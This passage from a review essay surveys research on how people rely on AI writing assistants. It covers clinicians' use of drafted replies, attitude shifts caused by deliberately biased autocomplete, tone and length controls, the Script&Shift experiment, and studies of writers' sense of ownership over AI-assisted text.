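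Welzel and Vincent use the term "adoption" for what they measured. They had checked that the suggestions were accurate, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't measure over-reliance, despite its title.

Records from real work also show a gap between using a draft and keeping its text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. In one example, the draft instructions were to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending a sample, and the clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus. An overlap score would count that change in medical advice the same way as any other change in wording.

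Welzel and Vincent also built an editor with bars that show how similar the user's writing is to AI text and move as the user writes. Four students each wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, using any language model they liked and pasting the AI text they consulted into the editor. One noticed a bar jump after pasting something, and another tried to lower the bars. A third, by contrast, said, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

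These reactions suggest that the bars can make people think about how much AI text they are using, but not that the text gets better. A low bar could also be falsely reassuring, because the office manager could lower it by rewording the suggestion, as in the second email, and still ask for the wrong day.

### Opinions that people take over

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts.

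*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey after the writing task, but that survey can't show how long the change lasted.

Writers who change their minds aren't necessarily over-relying on the assistant, because it may have offered a good argument they hadn't considered. A larger follow-up makes this explanation less satisfying. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 2,582 people, for which they had registered their plans in advance. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science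 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than prewritten arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, so the arguments alone don't seem to account for the whole effect. The researchers attribute it to users writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe.

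*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, also tested warnings. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterward, but neither warning prevented the shift in attitudes. This surprised the researchers because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

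The warnings in the InkSync editor were more successful, but they marked individual claims and came with searches for checking them. A writer can look up whether a museum charges admission, but not whether standardized testing is good for education. A warning about bias also doesn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how careful writers could still end up with a slanted text. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Suppose a writer agrees with four arguments for social media and four against it. If the assistant offers only the four against, she can accept them all and produce a one-sided post without adopting any argument she disagrees with. The study doesn't strictly establish causation. Its assistant was also designed to be opinionated, so an ordinary one may have a weaker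 effect.

### Whether a tone control would protect the writer

A tone control probably wouldn't keep a writer from taking over the model's opinion, though this is an inference, because none of these experiments included one. It changes how the text makes an argument, but the argument still comes from the model. If the draft says "Social media makes teenagers lonely", a formal setting might produce "Social media use may contribute to loneliness among adolescents". The new claim is more cautious but still on the same side. The writer would have to ask for the other side, and she might not think to if she hadn't noticed the slant.

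Adjusting the tone of a sentence might help a writer a little by making her read it again. But close reading mostly helps her judge what the text says, and the participants in *Reactive Writers* were already rejecting ideas they disagreed with.

Some tone settings could slant what users write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier research in which people wrote more positive reviews when their predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative. Someone reviewing a mediocre restaurant might choose Friendly to sound polite and end up recommending the food. She would at least know she had chosen the setting, unlike a person whose assistant has a hidden slant.

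A control labeled by opinion, such as one running from "for" to "against", would address the problem more directly. If the writer tried both ends, it could show her arguments she would otherwise have missed.

### Control over ideas, structure and length

Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the Writing Process*, tested Script&Shift, a tool that gives writers control while they are still working on ideas and structure, before they would usually adjust tone. Writers build an essay in movable layers and use separate AI assistants for tasks such as brainstorming, adding detail and giving feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 90 undergraduates to Script&Shift, a chat interface or an editor without AI, with 30 in each group. Both AI tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students wrote an essay of 800 to 1,000 words about advertising, based on documents they received.

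| Average | Script&Shift | Chat | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 6.59 | 3.34 | 5.83 |
| Comfortable publishing in own name (1 to 7) | 5.90 | 3.21 | 4.90 |
| Essay kept original voice (1 to 7) | 6.62 | 6.10 | Not asked |
| AI did not replace own writing (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.07 | Not asked |
| Essay score | 5.34 | 4.52 | 5.04 |

Students who used Script&Shift felt more in control than students who wrote without any AI, even though those without AI chose every word themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the students without AI had a different idea of what "control" meant. How much control writers feel may therefore depend more on how well the work is going than on how much of the text they choose themselves.

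The chat group's answers are also hard to reconcile. These students reported little control and weren't comfortable publishing their essays, but they strongly agreed that the essays kept their voice and that the AI hadn't replaced their writing. The two AI groups' ratings of control differed by about four standard deviations, which is very large for a change of interface. The chat group's low ratings may reflect frustration with the chat window rather than a sense that the chatbot had taken over their essays.

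Raters also looked for signs of thinking in the essays. They found more analysis in the Script&Shift essays than in the chat essays (p = .020) or those written without AI (p = .007). They also found more evaluation of the sources in the Script&Shift essays than in the chat essays (p = .033), but this weaker result could easily be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. The groups did not differ clearly in how they applied, explained or combined the sources.

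The chat group probably copied or paraphrased more source material, which the paper labels "Knowledge". The paper also reports better "Knowledge" for Script&Shift, but the test statistic for that result is in the opposite direction from those for analysis and evaluation.

The essay scores don't show which tool produced better work. Scores for Script&Shift and chat differed by 0.82 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The researchers also didn't count factual errors, so an essay that analyzed a false claim well could still have scored highly.

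Script&Shift's results can't be credited to one-click controls, either. Students whose essays showed many signs of thinking used the brainstorming assistant most, while those whose essays showed few relied mainly on feedback features that didn't let them write their own instructions. This pattern may only reflect which features stronger students chose, but it gives no reason to expect that a one-click control, such as a "Friendly" button, would improve users' thinking.

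The length of a tool's suggestions matters too. A 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues compared sentence suggestions with paragraph suggestions. Paragraph suggestions improved the writing, but longer suggestions made writers less satisfied, according to *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel) reports that suggestions also reduced writers' sense that the text was their own, and that paragraphs reduced it more than sentences did.

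According to research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG*, longer suggestions may also have more influence on the opinions people express. A setting for how much the model writes at a time (not a Shorten button) could therefore affect reliance more than a tone slider would.

### Who feels like the author

Draxler and colleagues (2024) studied people writing postcards with AI and found what they called the AI ghostwriter effect. When the AI wrote the whole message, people felt little ownership of it but didn't name the AI as its author, as Joshi and Vogel recount. People felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text. They also claimed authorship more readily when they had help from an AI than from another person, according to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025).

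In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested whether design can preserve writers' feeling of ownership. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach named Emma. The tool suggested at most one sentence at a time, only when the writer asked, and showed it in gray until the writer accepted it. For half the participants, chosen at random, the model imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied.

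On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the model, so short suggestions didn't prevent people from taking over a good deal of text. But each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so the type of document, rather than the AI, may explain part of the drop in ownership. For example, people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email.

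The evidence on imitating the writer's style is stronger because the researchers assigned the imitation at random. It raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text by about five percentage points, or ten words in a text of 200. It had almost no effect on writing quality (−0.01 points) or the effort people reported. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a style setting affects the amount of text people keep, although the software chose the style and users couldn't adjust it.

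Zhang, Bu and Dhillon recommend five design features: help only on request, short suggestions, imitation of the writer's voice, an AI that acts as a coach, and clear marking of AI text before the writer accepts it. Their experiment supports only the imitation of voice. Writers still felt less ownership of their text when the AI acted as a coach. The other three features were the same for everyone who had AI help, so the study can't show whether they made a difference.

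Making people work harder can also increase their sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel had 29 people write prompts for short stories. In one condition, anyone who wanted to submit a short prompt had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, and in another they had to hold down a button for up to a minute. The slider had no direct effect on the story, but median ownership was 47.5 out of 100 with the slider, 41 with the button and 28.25 with an ordinary prompt box.

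People also wrote longer prompts with the slider (a median of 49 words against 15), so their stories contained more of their own ideas. But ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant felt a deeper connection to the story because "I sort of had to work for it". Participants always used the ordinary prompt box first, so practice or growing interest in the task may explain some of the increase.

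In a second experiment, 30 other people also received AI suggestions for extending their prompts. The median prompt grew to about 150 words with the slider or button, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. If effort matters this much, DimSteer's sliders could reduce ownership somewhat by saving users effort.

Writers also differ in what they want to own. Carrera and colleagues interviewed 18 writers and distinguish ownership based on style, ideas and effort. Reza and colleagues, who interviewed 15 writers and reviewed 109 papers, found that academics cared most about owning the planning, while creative writers wanted control over the wording and revision. A tone slider leaves a researcher's ideas mostly unchanged, but it takes over the wording, which a novelist is most likely to want to control.

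### Feeling full ownership of an error

A writer can feel that a text is entirely her own and still have over-relied on the model. Suppose the formal boiler email contains the invented legal claim about repairs within 24 hours. The office manager spends ten minutes adjusting the tone until the email sounds like her, then sends it without checking the claim. A colleague pastes in a similar draft, looks up the law and deletes the claim. The colleague has not over-relied on the model, but feels less ownership than the office manager and sees the email as the machine's work.

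Imitating the writer's voice could make such errors harder to notice. In the cover letters that Zhang, Bu and Dhillon examined, suggestions without a personal style sometimes sounded more confident than the rest of the draft justified, which made them seem out of place. An exaggeration in the writer's usual style would stand out less. The researchers didn't check whether people accepted more false statements along with the extra text, so this too is an inference.

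Ownership might also make people more careful. The questionnaire that Zhang, Bu and Dhillon used includes responsibility as part of ownership, so under the empowerment hypothesis people would check more. In Liu and colleagues' study, several people who kept few errors said they had an outline or a picture in mind before they turned to the chatbot. One said, "I modified GPT's responses to my own."

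Whether a writer notices errors may depend on where her feeling of ownership comes from. If she starts with her own plan, she can compare the draft with it, so she may notice when the draft says something she didn't mean or doesn't believe. Imitating her voice or making her move a slider 225 times can increase her sense of ownership without giving her anything to check the draft against. This explanation is untested, because the ownership studies included no planted errors, and Liu and colleagues asked their participants about trust and strategy but not about ownership.
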